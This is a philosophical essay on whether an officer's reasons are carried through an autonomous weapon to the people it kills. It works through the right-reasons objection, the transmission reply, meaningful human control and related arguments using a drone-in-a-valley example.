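# Whether human judgment can be transmitted through an autonomous weapon to its targets

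## The right-reasons objection and the reply that humans have already judged

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Suppose an army officer has one, a small aircraft that carries a warhead, a camera and a computer. At six in the morning she programs it to destroy tanks in a certain valley for the next six hours, launches it and turns to other work. At half past ten, the computer matches a shape on the valley road to its stored pattern for a tank. The aircraft dives and kills three soldiers in the tank, which the officer did not know existed.

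Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons concerns mistakes, such as taking a bus for a tank or a surrendering soldier for a fighting one. Better machines might end that part of the dispute. But suppose nothing went wrong in the valley. The war was just, the tank belonged to the enemy, and a human gunner on the ridge would have fired at it too. Some philosophers hold that the killing was still wrong in one respect, because the weapon that selected and struck the tank had no reasons for doing so. Others reply that the officer had good reasons and that her weapon transmitted them to its target.

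### Who decides, and when

An attack of this kind always involves people, because a human programmer has to set the mission before the weapon can operate unguided (Leveringhaus 2022, *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*). Such a weapon is called an out-of-the-loop system, meaning that no operator orders each strike or stands by to cancel it.

The human decisions come at different times. Designers, perhaps years earlier, choose the sensors and set the target profile, which is the set of sensed features (an outline, a heat pattern, a radar echo) that makes the weapon treat something as a target. They also decide whether anyone can recall the weapon. Planners then set the mission parameters: target type, area, duration, and the conditions for attacking or aborting. Finally, someone decides to launch at a particular place and time. In the valley, the officer did the planning and launching herself, but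 she used the target profile the designers had set.

The launch decision alone requires a general to consider a great deal. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) cite a list of these considerations from Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. It includes the possible presence of civilians, the weapon's ability to comply with the law in that particular place, the staff's ability to switch it off at once, and the chance that the enemy could tamper with its software. Once an out-of-the-loop weapon is launched, nobody makes any further decisions. Even when the program limits the weapon to tanks, Leveringhaus writes, it remains hard to predict "where, when, and which enemy tank it would attack".

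### The right-reasons objection

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, raise two objections to autonomous weapons. The first is that moral judgment can't be codified in rules that get every case right, so a machine that runs on rules will sometimes judge badly. The second, the right-reasons objection, would apply even if the machine never erred.

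The right-reasons objection starts from the just war tradition, the body of thought on when and how one may fight. Writers in that tradition have held since Augustine that a soldier's reasons for killing matter. The objection adds that acting for a reason takes a mind. On one common view, it requires having a belief and a desire that together lead to the act; on another, it requires taking some consideration to count in favour of the act. According to the objection, a computer does neither, so an autonomous weapon cannot kill for the reasons that justify the killing, even where such reasons exist and a conscientious soldier would have caused the same death.

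The argument relies largely on two imagined soldiers. The first is a racist fighting in a just war against people whose ethnicity he hates. He follows the rules, spares civilians and uses no more force than he should, but he kills each enemy out of hatred. Most people sense that something is wrong with what he does, even though his outward conduct is correct. The second is a sociopath who hates no one. He too kills only those he may kill, but he gives no moral weight to the fact that a person will die. Anyone uneasy about sending him to war should be uneasy about sending a machine, which is in the same condition or a worse one. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins add in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that the sociopath, unlike the machine, at least knows what his own life is worth to him. Purves and colleagues admit that some sociopaths get into real armies because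 recruiters cannot easily screen them out. They regret this but think it quite different from a national policy of sending sociopaths to war in large numbers, to which they compare fielding autonomous weapons.

They present the objection as pro tanto, meaning that it always counts for something but other reasons can outweigh it. They do not argue for an absolute ban, and they allow that a machine that made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers might still be the better choice. On their view, the wrong arises when a device makes a choice that nobody's reasons govern. They concede that a landmine able to tell soldiers from civilians would be an improvement on an ordinary one, but they think it would face an objection that the ordinary mine does not, because only the improved mine would choose whom to kill.

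Some critics reply that a machine that cannot act for the right reasons cannot act for the wrong ones either. Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to devise the objection, grant that it "cuts both ways". If most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern with motives would count in favour of replacing them. Young (2022) goes further in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*. He thinks it morally preferable to send weapons that are incapable of acting for the wrong reasons, because real troops are at best likely to act for the right ones. These arguments concern which force to send and do not address the claim that no one's reasons lie behind the strike.

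### The transmission reply

The transmission reply contradicts that claim. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an essay on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), says that autonomous machines "inherit their goals from us". Michael Robillard takes a stricter view in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*. He treats the machine as making no decisions of its own and merely acting on conditional orders that people wrote into it. The reply's premises are as follows.

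1. A killing in war escapes the right-reasons objection if some person kills for the reasons that justify it.
2. When a person kills by means of a tool, the reasons for the killing are that person's reasons. The tool needs none.
3. The people who designed, set and launched the autonomous weapon decided, for reasons that justified the decision, to attack whatever met its mission parameters.
4. The weapon is their tool. What it does at the target carries out their decision and adds no other.
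5. So when the weapon kills, those people kill by means of it, for the reasons that justify the killing, and the objection fails.

Premise 2 is hard to reject for ordinary tools. A rifle does not act for reasons, and nobody thinks a justified shot is worse because of that.

Skerker and colleagues attack premise 4. In their view, a soldier gives up the right not to be attacked only to others who can grasp what it means to take a life, which includes enemy soldiers but not machines. The enemy soldier also cannot pass the permission on, just as an accountant whose client lets him read her financial papers does not have her permission to send them to another firm. A soldier who fires a gun targets the enemy, however far the bullet flies. But when an officer launches an autonomous weapon, they argue, the weapon does the targeting, and the officer does not count as having targeted the people it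 kills.

They then concede that a weapon too simple to follow the moral rules of war is only a means, and that the person who uses it does the killing. By that standard the aircraft over the valley, which has a picture of a tank and a map, looks like a mere means. So premise 4 seems safe for simple weapons, and their argument applies mainly to future machines that could weigh, say, civilian deaths against military gain. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, likewise allows that the strongest form of his own objection depends on regarding the robot as the killer. Two of the right-reasons objectors, Jenkins and Purves, made a further concession in their 2016 reply to Sparrow, also titled *Robots and Respect*, where they called it an illusion that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones in the respect they transmit to the enemy. If a cruise missile and an autonomous weapon transmit respect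 equally well, it is not obvious why they should differ in transmitting reasons.

### General and particular judgment

Premise 3 has a separate difficulty, even if everyone agrees that the weapon is a tool. A general judgment is a decision that one may attack anything of a certain description in a certain area and period. A particular judgment is a decision that one may attack this person or object, here and now. The officer made a general judgment at six o'clock, but nobody made a particular judgment at half past ten.

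Leveringhaus makes nearly the same distinction. He separates the programmer's macro-choice, to kill enemy combatants, from the machine's micro-choice of one combatant over the two beside him, and he thinks the micro-choice does no moral harm. When an artillery operator fires a mortar shell towards an enemy position, the shell may kill one man and miss the next. The man it kills dies because he was a combatant in the wrong place. Leveringhaus uses the comparison to defend autonomous weapons against the charge that they violate human dignity, but it supports the transmission reply just as well, since no one doubts that the artillery operator has reasons for firing.

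The comparison is limited, though. The operator aims at a position as it is now, and the shell lands within a minute or so. His judgment about whom he will kill is general, like the officer's, but his judgment about where and when is specific, while the officer's was general about those too.

That does not refute premise 3. Someone with good reason to think that every tank in the valley is a fair target has good reason to think it of this tank, whichever it turns out to be. But the inference is only as reliable as the description "tank in the valley". Suppose there could have been a tank there that the officer would have spared, such as one whose crew were trying to surrender and so were hors de combat, out of the fight and protected from attack. Then the description was a summary of what she judged, and the weapon received only the summary. This connects the point about codification to the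 right-reasons objection, although Purves and colleagues argue for the two separately. They cite Mill, who thought that nobody can frame rules of conduct that need no exceptions. If Mill was right, the mission parameters will usually omit some part of a judgment. That part may be very small when the targets are submarines in an empty stretch of ocean, and large when they are people.

### Reasons and blame

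Whether the killing is done for the officer's reasons is a separate question from whether she is to blame if it goes badly. Sparrow's older and better-known argument, that no one could justly be held responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, is about blame. Leveringhaus rejects it, arguing that whoever launches the weapon may be unable to foresee what it will do at a given moment, but knows that it may do something unforeseen and chooses to impose that risk on the people in its path.

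Even if he is right, this supports the transmission reply less than it might seem to, because people and states can be answerable for deaths that express no reason of theirs. In Afghanistan, Staff Sergeant Robert Bales left his base without authorisation and went on a shooting rampage among civilians. Leveringhaus recounts that the United States paid compensation to those affected, although Bales had acted outside the chain of command. The payment does not imply that he killed for the army's reasons. Similarly, the officer could be fully answerable for the deaths of the tank's crew even if they died for no reason that she had at half past ten.

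### What carrying reasons forward would take

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the most exact account of what the reply requires. They write about "meaningful human control", a phrase from the diplomatic debate on autonomous weapons. It refers to the principle that humans, not computers, should stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many people endorsed the principle without a theory of what it meant. The two philosophers borrow one from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Fischer and Ravizza mostly had in mind mechanisms inside one person's head, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let the mechanism include devices. If the officer acts through the aircraft, the aircraft has to be part of what responds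 to reasons.

This gives them the tracking condition: a system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human moral reasons and to the facts that bear on them. To say what "respond" means they use a pair of conditionals from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Let P be the proposition that the object on the road is an enemy tank. The weapon tracks P if both of these hold:

- if P were true, the weapon would classify the object as an enemy tank;
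- if P were false, the weapon would not.

The conditionals are about what would happen across a range of circumstances, so one correct strike is little evidence that they hold. The paper's example is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies without fail. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in the background, and the program had learned to detect snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The paper does not require perfect reliability. How reliable the response has to be depends on the purpose, and someone has to set the threshold.

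The system must track reasons as well as facts, so that its behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons changed. Suppose the officer wanted the tanks destroyed because they threatened a bridge that her side needed. If her side had given up the bridge at nine, her reason would have lapsed, and a weapon that tracked it would have held off. Her weapon would still have dived. It might detect enemy tanks very reliably, but it would follow her reason only as long as the presence of a tank happened to coincide with a threat to the bridge.

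The transmission reply requires the weapon to be the officer's means in a sense strong enough for premise 4, and tracking is a plausible account of that sense. Without tracking, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say, the system resembles a person acting under a potent drug or a phobia, whose mind still causes the behaviour but has no rational control over it. A defender of the right-reasons objection may feel that tracking misses the point, since the mercury in a thermometer (an example from the paper) tracks the temperature of the room and no one credits it with reasons, but the reply does not require the weapon to have reasons.

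The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons count, so a weapon could meet it by following the reasons of designers or legislators when these differ from the officer's. It also does not require the reasons to be good. On their account, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, and uses it unlawfully for that advantage, satisfies the condition because the weapon responds to what he wants it to respond to. Tracking would therefore support premise 4, but premise 3 would still need its own argument.

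Its companion, the tracing condition, requires that at least one human involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. The name comes from cases like the drunk driver, who could not control his car when he hit someone but whose responsibility traces back to his choice to drink. Tracing responsibility is very different from transmitting reasons, since the driver presumably had some reason to drink, but it was not a reason to run anybody over. The tracing condition can also fail when everyone means well. If the programmers know the weapon's limits but leave its use to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility for its use but overrate the weapon, no single person meets both requirements.

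Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven support the reply on one important point. They agree with the legal scholar Mark Roorda that a person can be in control without being near the act in space or time, whereas writers such as Peter Asaro require a human decision close to each attack. Roorda also believes that sound planning under existing NATO targeting procedures would be enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree, because they doubt that commanders can in practice assess everything on a list like Saxon's. Writing in 2018, they thought the robotic systems of the day would fail the tracking condition on an unstructured battlefield, but they left open that later systems might pass if their users used them only for the right kind of operation.

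### Four questions for the cases

The premises and the two conditions yield four questions that one can put to a real weapon or incident.

1. **Did the judgment cover this target or only a class?** Premise 3 speaks of whatever met the mission parameters. The wider the class and the longer the period, the more the reply relies on a description that someone wrote without the target in view.
2. **Did its reasons still hold at the strike?** A decision can be right at six and have nothing left to support it at half past ten. If the reasons had lapsed, a weapon that delivered the decision faithfully delivered one that no longer justified the killing.
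3. **Did the weapon respond to those reasons or to a stand-in for them?** Sensors pick up shapes, heat and radio signals. None of these is a reason to kill anyone, so everything depends on how closely the sensed features keep company with the facts that are.
4. **Could anyone have revised the decision?** A gunner on the ridge can hold her fire, out of doubt or simply out of pity, and Leveringhaus locates human agency in exactly this power to refuse an order. While she could stop and does not, the judgment is still hers at the moment she fires. The officer's judgment was hers at six, and for the next four and a half hours she had no way to take it back.

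## Robillard's thought experiment: people carrying out the weapon's program

Suppose the officer's army had no computer small enough to fit in her aircraft. The aircraft still has its camera and warhead, but it radios its pictures to an office building at home, where clerks do by hand what the software would have done. One clerk measures the outline of a dark patch. Another divides its length by its width and writes the result on a slip of paper. Others compare the slip with printed tables and add up scores. If the total exceeds a number that the designers chose years ago, the last clerk turns a key and the aircraft dives. The officer sends the building the same instructions she would have given the computer, to attack tanks in this valley until noon. The clerks work impossibly fast, so the aircraft still dives at half past ten and kills the same three soldiers.

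In *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, Robillard mentions such a building only in passing, as "an office building full of workers", and does not describe their duties. He claims that it makes no moral difference whether people or software carry out a collective decision procedure. In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, the article behind that short essay, he describes an autonomous weapon that is not a genuine agent as a social institution in physical form. The rules of an ordinary institution, such as a tax office, continue to determine outcomes when the people who wrote them are absent, but nobody thinks the rules themselves decide anything. If the weapon is like that, only its designers and users decide to kill, as premise 4 of the transmission reply requires.

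### Agent or not

Robillard argues that the weapon either is or is not an agent in the morally relevant sense, and the building example addresses one of these possibilities. An agent, for him, can guide itself by reasons for acting and believing, bear responsibility, and have rights or interests.

If the weapon is not an agent, responsibility for what it does falls on the people in the causal chain, depending on how much each of them knew or should have known about the harm and whether they could have acted otherwise. Robillard treats an accident that nobody could have foreseen like any other equipment failure. If the weapon is an agent, it bears part of the responsibility, but people also owe it something, and they may wrong it by switching it off, reprogramming it or making it fight their wars. Robillard admits that he could be mistaken about which of these is true, since a learning algorithm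 might come to make decisions that were truly its own. He rules out a weapon that makes genuine decisions without being answerable for them, and he accuses both Sparrow and Purves and colleagues of assuming that there could be one.

But something can have some of the capacities on Robillard's list without having the others. Suppose a handler releases an attack dog into a field where two men are standing, and it bites the man on the left. The dog has interests, and in some sense it chose its victim, but nobody holds it responsible. Robillard can easily say that the handler is to blame, but it is harder to say whose reasons lie behind the bite. The handler's reasons explain why the dog bit a man in that field, while something about the dog explains why it bit the man on the left. So a creature well short of moral agency can weaken the connection between a person's reasons and a particular victim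 without reducing that person's responsibility. Robillard's own wording allows for such cases, because he says that a machine with some autonomy would bear responsibility in proportion to how much it had. That makes autonomy a matter of degree, which fits badly with an either-or.

Schieman, in *The Soldier's Share*, gives a better description of this middle ground. He borrows a distinction between two senses of autonomy from Heather Roff, who writes on the ethics of military robots. In the first sense, an autonomous being gives laws to itself, which only a moral agent can do. The second sense goes back to the Greek *exousia*, a power to act that someone else may have granted. A weapon could have the second kind, a delegated power to select targets, without the first. Like Robillard, Schieman places the blame on the people who delegate. But delegating a choice leaves something for the delegate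 to decide, and in the valley the officer left open which tank, where and when.

Whether that matters depends on how the weapon chooses its target. If the designers wrote every rule, one could trace the choice of this tank back through the clerks' tables to decisions people had made. A commenter on Robillard's post pointed out that a weapon with a trained neural network works differently. People program it to learn and to fire according to how the scene in front of it relates to what it has learned, but nobody writes the rule that connects the two. In the office building, the printed tables would contain millions of numbers that no one chose. The clerks could still do the arithmetic and the key would still turn. The building and the software would be alike, as Robillard says, but in both cases nobody could say why this dark patch led to an attack and the next one did not.

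A similar gap can exist even when people make every choice themselves. Robillard concedes that what a weapon does might not match the intentions of any of the people who contributed to it. He attributes this to the blind spots of collective action in general, not to anything special about the machine. Suppose, for example, that three analysts in the building vote on two questions, and the procedure orders an attack if a majority says yes to both.

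| | Is it an enemy tank? | Is its crew still fighting? | So should we attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second analyst | Yes | No | No |
| Third analyst | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The procedure orders the attack because two of the three analysts vote yes on each question, yet two of the three think there should be no attack. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. All three analysts may be answerable for the result, along with whoever chose the voting rule, so Robillard's account of responsibility still holds. But only the first analyst had reasons for the attack that killed the tank's crew. The fact that people built every part of an institution does not show that it carries anyone's reasons to the target.

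### What the clerks add

A clerk can put down her pencil. Whether that makes the building morally different from the software depends on what the clerks know.

If twenty of the clerks see the picture and understand what the key does, and each has an independent one-in-twenty chance of balking at an attack that ought not to happen, the chance that at least one balks is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. This overstates the safeguard, because people who work side by side tend to copy each other, and clerks who sometimes balk at bad attacks will sometimes balk at good ones. The software has no equivalent safeguard. A programmer can add conditions for aborting, but these become part of the procedure, which the people in the building would follow too.

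Robillard could answer that a clerk who refuses to pass on her slip has stopped following the procedure, so she is no longer part of the comparison. That is fair, but the clerks still differ from the software even if none of them ever refuses. A clerk who looks at the picture, knows what will happen and passes on the slip has let the attack go ahead when she could have stopped it. If twenty clerks do this at half past ten, twenty people have made something like a particular judgment about that tank, while the software gives the same output without those judgments.

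If each clerk sees only numbers and believes she is processing insurance claims, she can resign, but she cannot refuse to kill, because she does not know she is helping to do it. This version of the building does resemble the software, and here Robillard's claim seems right. If a man gives a nurse a poisoned dose and she administers it in good faith, criminal law has long treated her as an innocent agent and him as the killer. In a similar way, the clerks would be the officer's innocent agents, and the officer would be the killer.

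Someone who holds the right-reasons objection can accept all of this and draw the opposite conclusion. Many would find it grotesque for an army to kill through hundreds of deceived clerks, so that nobody who knew what was happening ever considered the people being killed. If the software is morally the same as that building of clerks, perhaps it is grotesque too. The comparison doesn't settle whether either is acceptable. Robillard, who writes that there are "no killer robots, just us", can at least insist that the people who organised the building are to blame for what is wrong with it.

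### Burri, Kershnar and Leveringhaus

Robillard names two philosophers with similar views. Burri (2017), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, argues against the idea that a targeting decision is always morally flawed simply because an autonomous weapon made it. His thesis allows that many such decisions are flawed for other reasons, and it does not require anybody's reasons to pass through the weapon. Burri also describes the weapon as making the decision, which Robillard would accept only if the weapon were an agent. Stephen Kershnar goes further, as the title of his 2013 chapter, *Autonomous Weapons Pose No Moral Problem*, shows. A defender of the transmission reply can welcome both conclusions, but neither would establish the reply. Killing the tank's crew could be permissible because of something about the crew, even if the weapon carried no one's reasons. Simpson and Müller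 (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, also argue that these weapons are permissible, while denying that responsibility is the crucial question.

Leveringhaus comes closest to the transmission reply but is not reassured by it. In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), he argues that autonomous weapons are best seen as carrying out targeting decisions that their human programmers have made, which is nearly premise 4. But he also argues that these weapons are morally bad because they replace human agency in war with artificial agency.

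The two claims look inconsistent, but they are easier to reconcile if carrying out a decision can involve making further ones. Otherwise, it is unclear what agency a weapon that only executes a decision could have that would replace a person's. Suppose a woman's will leaves her books to her friends and tells the executor to divide them as he thinks best. She has decided that her friends will get the books, but the executor still decides who gets which book. In his later essay, Leveringhaus similarly says that an autonomous weapon may have more leeway than an automatic one in translating its orders into action. His complaint is mostly that no person is involved at that stage who could still revise the decision to kill.

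Leveringhaus's position is a problem for anyone who expects the transmission reply to end the argument, because one can accept that humans made the targeting decision and still object to how the weapon carries it out.

### Sparrow on intention and respect

Sparrow draws on Thomas Nagel's *War and Massacre* (1972), which argues that some ways of fighting are wrong whatever they achieve. Nagel held that whatever one intentionally does to another person must be "aimed at him as a subject", and that the other person should be able to recognise it and see himself as its object. On Sparrow's reading, this requires a relationship between the killer and the target even in war. The killer has to acknowledge the facts that make the other person a legitimate target, and therefore that the target might have been someone with a right not to be attacked. That relationship seems to be missing when an autonomous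 weapon launches an attack, and Sparrow thinks this explains much of the popular horror at killer robots.

Sparrow then raises the obvious reply that, if the robot is only a tool, the relationship holds between the officer who releases it and the people she means to kill. She does not know who they are, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates a thousand kilometres away. Who they will be may not even be settled at launch, but the same is true of mines and roadside bombs, which kill whoever triggers them. If the relationship can exist with those weapons, he sees no clear reason why it could not exist with an autonomous one.

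The cruise missile supports the reply less than the mine does. A missile officer who doesn't know whom the missile will kill could usually find out from a better intelligence report, since most of the people at those coordinates are already there. The valley officer could have had a perfect report at six o'clock and still not have known whom she would kill, because the crew might then have had orders to drive somewhere else. In this respect, her weapon is like a mine. Sparrow admits that people feel uneasy about mines and notes that the Ottawa treaty prohibits the use and stockpiling of anti-personnel mines. He adds that the comparison might make people less comfortable with the familiar weapons rather than more comfortable with the new ones.

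Skerker and colleagues read Nagel as concerned chiefly with the person attacked, which would make the officer's state of mind irrelevant. On their reading, an attack respects that person if it responds to something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, but not if it responds to his ethnicity or location. A sophisticated weapon could make that distinction. If this reading is right, the attack must be connected to the target's own conduct, and a well-made target profile could supply that connection. A profile for tanks supplies it fairly well, because people do not usually crew a tank by accident. A weapon that attacked anyone who moved inside a marked area would supply it poorly, however good the officer's reasons for marking the area.

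### The trouble with clever tools

Sparrow's chief doubt about transmission is that the more advocates praise autonomous weapons for making complicated decisions without human help, the harder it is to believe that the weapons connect the killer and the killed directly enough. Even if the machine is not a moral agent, it might be an "artificial agent", with enough agency, or enough of an imitation of it, to interfere with the transmission of intention.

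His definition of an autonomous weapon helps to explain the worry. It includes only machines complex enough that, even when they work perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what they will attack and why. The officer could not have said at six which tank her aircraft would strike, but she could have said that it would strike because something looked like a tank. With a weapon whose behaviour comes from machine learning, she might be unable to say even that. It would then be hard to maintain that the weapon acted on her reasons, because she would not know what it had responded to.

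Sparrow does not press the point far. He suspects it depends on a richer notion of autonomy than the one he has assumed, and he concedes that at least some of the "autonomous" weapons laboratories were planning when he wrote would have no agency. He thinks we should arguably regard these as transmitting the intentions of the people who command their use.

This concession creates a problem for the transmission reply. The simple weapon is the one most plausibly called a tool, but it is also the least responsive to the officer's judgment. It will strike a tank whose crew is climbing out with raised hands, because it cannot detect surrender. A more capable weapon might recognise the surrender and hold off, as she would have wanted, and by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition it would be the better instrument of her reasons. On Sparrow's view, it would also look more like an agent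 in its own right and so less like her instrument.

The better response is to doubt that a weapon's intelligence breaks the connection between the officer's judgment and the target. Translating takes far more intelligence than photocopying, yet a good translator conveys what the author meant, while a broken photocopier fails to reproduce even the words. The officer should worry about a weapon that decides on grounds she would reject or cannot discover. This risk is probably greater with complex weapons, but it comes from the difference between their grounds and hers, which can also arise with a simple weapon.

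### When what arrives is disrespect

Sparrow has a further argument, which grants that intention does pass through the weapon. Convention partly determines what counts as respectful treatment, as it does with prisoners and the dead. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow cites a 2013 survey in which Americans were strongly hostile to letting robots kill people. He takes this hostility to mean that most people already regard such a killing as treating a human being like vermin. On this view, the officer does stand in a relationship to the tank's crew, but a disrespectful one.

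A defender might point out that the missile that kills the targets could be identical to one that a helicopter pilot would fire. Sparrow answers that anyone who calls the robot a tool has to count the whole robot as the weapon. The officer launches an autonomous weapon, and the missile is only part of it. This neatly uses the transmission reply against its supporters. They need the robot to be the officer's means of killing, so they cannot exclude it when somebody asks whether her means is decent.

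Skerker and colleagues are not persuaded, because the weapons usually thought evil in themselves, such as poison gas, napalm and flamethrowers, are cruel to the people they hit, and autonomous weapons need not be. They also want the survey evidence examined critically before anyone treats it as decisive. Sparrow himself allows that the argument would eventually lapse if the revulsion faded, as it did with artillery and submarines. Since the argument rests on public feeling in 2013, it needs to be reassessed as that feeling changes.

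Even if Sparrow is right, his argument does not support the right-reasons objection, because people can act for good reasons in a degrading way. A judge who mocks a prisoner while passing a just sentence wrongs him, but the sentence still rests on the evidence. Similarly, if using the officer's weapon expresses contempt for the crew, that may be enough reason to ban it, but it would not show that no person's reasons led to their deaths.

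### A permission that cannot be passed on

For Skerker and colleagues, the problem is whether the officer had permission to use the weapon in this way, rather than whether her intention reaches the target.

Their argument starts from the moral equality of combatants, the traditional doctrine that soldiers on both sides may kill each other if they follow the rules, whichever side has the better cause. They explain it by everyone's duty to support just institutions, including those of other countries. A tourist, for example, has to obey foreign police officers who are doing their job properly, because otherwise the police could not protect the people in their care. In war, the same duty leads each soldier to give up the right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers who follow the rules, in return for permission to attack them. This unsigned arrangement, which they call the martial contract, is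 meant as a model of what soldiers take on when they enlist.

A party to such a contract must be able to bear duties, which means being able to hold back because someone else's rights require it, and to understand why they do. Dogs and small children cannot do this, and Skerker and colleagues think an army that sent trained dogs or children to kill enemy soldiers would wrong the soldiers they killed. A business executive cannot hand his authority in a negotiation to his seven-year-old daughter, and they think the officer likewise cannot hand her own permission to a machine.

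They answer Robillard that even if the weapon only follows conditional orders its designers wrote, soldiers have no contract with designers. If they did, an enemy pilot could justly kill a retired engineer for having helped to design a threatening aircraft thirty years before. This reply somewhat weakens premise 3, which relies on the judgment of everyone who designed, set and launched the weapon. If only the officer stands in the right relationship to the tank's crew, the designers' judgment about what counts as a tank helps her only to the extent that she has made it her own. Perhaps she can do this, as a gunner trusts a sight that someone else has calibrated, but she would have to know a good deal about how the weapon recognises tanks.

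The main argument is weaker because it rests on the assumption that launching the weapon transfers the officer's permission. According to the transmission reply, launching it is a way of using that permission. Its example of the accountant, who may not send a client's papers to another firm, works because people there would read them. If he checks the papers with a calculator, he has not passed them to anybody. The dispute is over whether the officer's weapon is more like the other firm or the calculator.

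If the deceived clerks in Robillard's building wore uniforms, they would count as enemy soldiers. They are adults who can bear duties, and Skerker and colleagues hold that the capacity to act for moral reasons is what matters, whether or not it is exercised. It would seem to follow that replacing a computer with clerks who know nothing about the killing could make a wrongful attack permissible, which is hard to believe. Skerker and colleagues might reply that the clerks target nobody, since they do not know what they are doing, and that the officer targets people through them. But then it is hard to see why she cannot target people through software that follows the same steps.

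They answer that a highly sophisticated weapon would have an "intermediate status", being agent enough to do the targeting itself but not to bear duties. To show that such a weapon is possible, they divide soldiers' errors into three kinds. A soldier may get the facts wrong, as when he mistakes a camera for a gun. He may know the facts but misjudge the morality of the situation. Or he may judge rightly but act badly, because he is tired or a moment too slow. A machine without any moral understanding could follow the rules of war better than people do by making fewer errors of fact and execution. This shows that good conduct does not require moral agency. But sharper sensors and faster reactions are improvements in a tool, and it is unclear why enough of them should mean that the weapon does the targeting instead of the officer.

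Their case of a missile officer on a submarine comes closer to the difference that matters. He never sees his victims, but he decides whom to target and can grasp how serious the decision is. The officer in the valley can also grasp the seriousness of what she is doing, but she has no identified target to think about.

### An order to a lieutenant

She would also lack one if she gave the job to a person. Suppose that at six she sends a lieutenant to the ridge with a gun and orders him to destroy any tank that enters the valley before noon. Her judgment is as general as before. At half past ten a tank appears, and the lieutenant looks at it and fires.

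The lieutenant adds a judgment of his own. He knows what the order is for, so he can work out how it applies to a case it does not mention. If the tank is towing an ambulance out of a ditch, he can ask himself what she would want instead of searching the order's wording for an exception. He can also refuse the order, and he must if it is plainly unlawful. When he fires, the killing rests on both her decision that tanks in the valley are fair targets and his decision that this tank is.

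Still, he fires for her reasons as well as his own. Schieman points out that soldiers act towards the ends of a political community, so their ends in war are never strictly their own. The lieutenant is a full moral agent, with more agency than any machine, but nobody would say his agency prevents her reasons from reaching the target. He transmits them by understanding and adopting them. This counts against Sparrow's suggestion that agency as such interferes with transmission. It seems that a person's reasons can pass through a rifle, which has no agency, and through a lieutenant, who has a great deal. They are most likely to fail to pass through something like the dog, which makes its own selections without understanding their purpose.

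Human judgment can also be lost when it is transmitted through a person. Schieman recounts the case of Steven Green, an American soldier in Iraq who left his post with others from his platoon and took part in the rape and murder of a fourteen-year-old girl and the murder of her family. Green had needed a waiver of his criminal record to enlist. During a screening for combat stress, he had said four times that he wanted to kill Iraqis, and he had written on a form that he had no other interests. His commanders kept him on duty. Schieman argues that they share the blame, because a commander has to judge whether the people she sends to use violence are capable of using it properly. He thinks the same duty applies to weapons and becomes more burdensome as they grow more sophisticated.

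If so, the officer's decision at six involves two judgments that are easy to confuse. She judges that tanks in this valley are fair targets, and that her instrument can be relied on to find them and leave everything else alone. She could be vague about the targets when she gave the order to the lieutenant, because he would supply what she had left out. If she sends the aircraft, she has to be right about its reliability, since nobody will correct its mistakes. But many lieutenants would also fire without thinking, misread the order, or refuse to carry out a proper one, so the comparison favours the human subordinate only to the extent that he uses his judgment well.

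### Does a general judgment cover each person killed?

The officer's decision and the strike fit together like the steps of a syllogism.

1. One may attack any tank in this valley before noon.
2. This is a tank in this valley, and it is not yet noon.
3. So one may attack this.

She asserted the first step at six o'clock. The software supplied something equivalent to the second at half past ten, but no person asserted the third.

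That alone is not a serious defect, since the third step follows from the other two. Doctors rely on such inferences. A cardiologist can set an implanted defibrillator to give a shock whenever the patient's heartbeat meets certain criteria. If it fires a year later, while she is asleep, it is natural to say that the patient received the shock for her reasons. She knew the patient and he agreed to the treatment, so her decision left only the time open. But if a shock can be given for her reasons a year later, it would be odd if this were no longer possible because a device also had to find out whom her decision applied to. If the second step is a plain matter of fact, leaving it to an instrument removes no moral judgment from the killing.

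The first step has to be true without exception, though, which raises the same difficulty again. An article in The Conversation compares two ways of killing a cat in Schrödinger's house. One is to steer a drone through the rooms by remote control, watching through its camera. The other is to send in a robot with software for recognising cats. The robot's programmer would also have to make sure that it did not kill Schrödinger. The drone's operator needs no such instruction, because she can see that he is not the cat. She also would not need to decide beforehand what to do if the cat were asleep in his lap.

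The same problem arises with tanks and ships. Sparrow mentions old tanks in playgrounds that children climb on, and a warship so badly holed that its whole crew is busy keeping it afloat. The ship is no longer a threat, but it may still look the same on radar. The officer can make the first step true by adding conditions, such as that the crew must still be fighting and the attack must not kill too many civilians. But then the second step is no longer purely factual. How many civilian deaths are too many depends, as Sparrow says, on the military advantage of the attack, what other means are available and what would happen if one waited. Deciding that a particular tank meets that condition therefore requires a moral judgment about that tank, which the officer did not make at six. Either nobody makes that judgment or the weapon does, in which case it is harder to claim that the weapon is only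 her tool.

The simple description is nearly enough in some places. Sparrow suggests that it might be possible to guarantee that destroying any military object in a distinct area would be justified if the fighting stays within that area, especially in the air or under water, and victory there would serve an important objective. He makes the same suggestion, more tentatively, for an area that civilians have had enough warning to leave. He adds that this does little to solve the problem of recognising people who have surrendered or can no longer fight.

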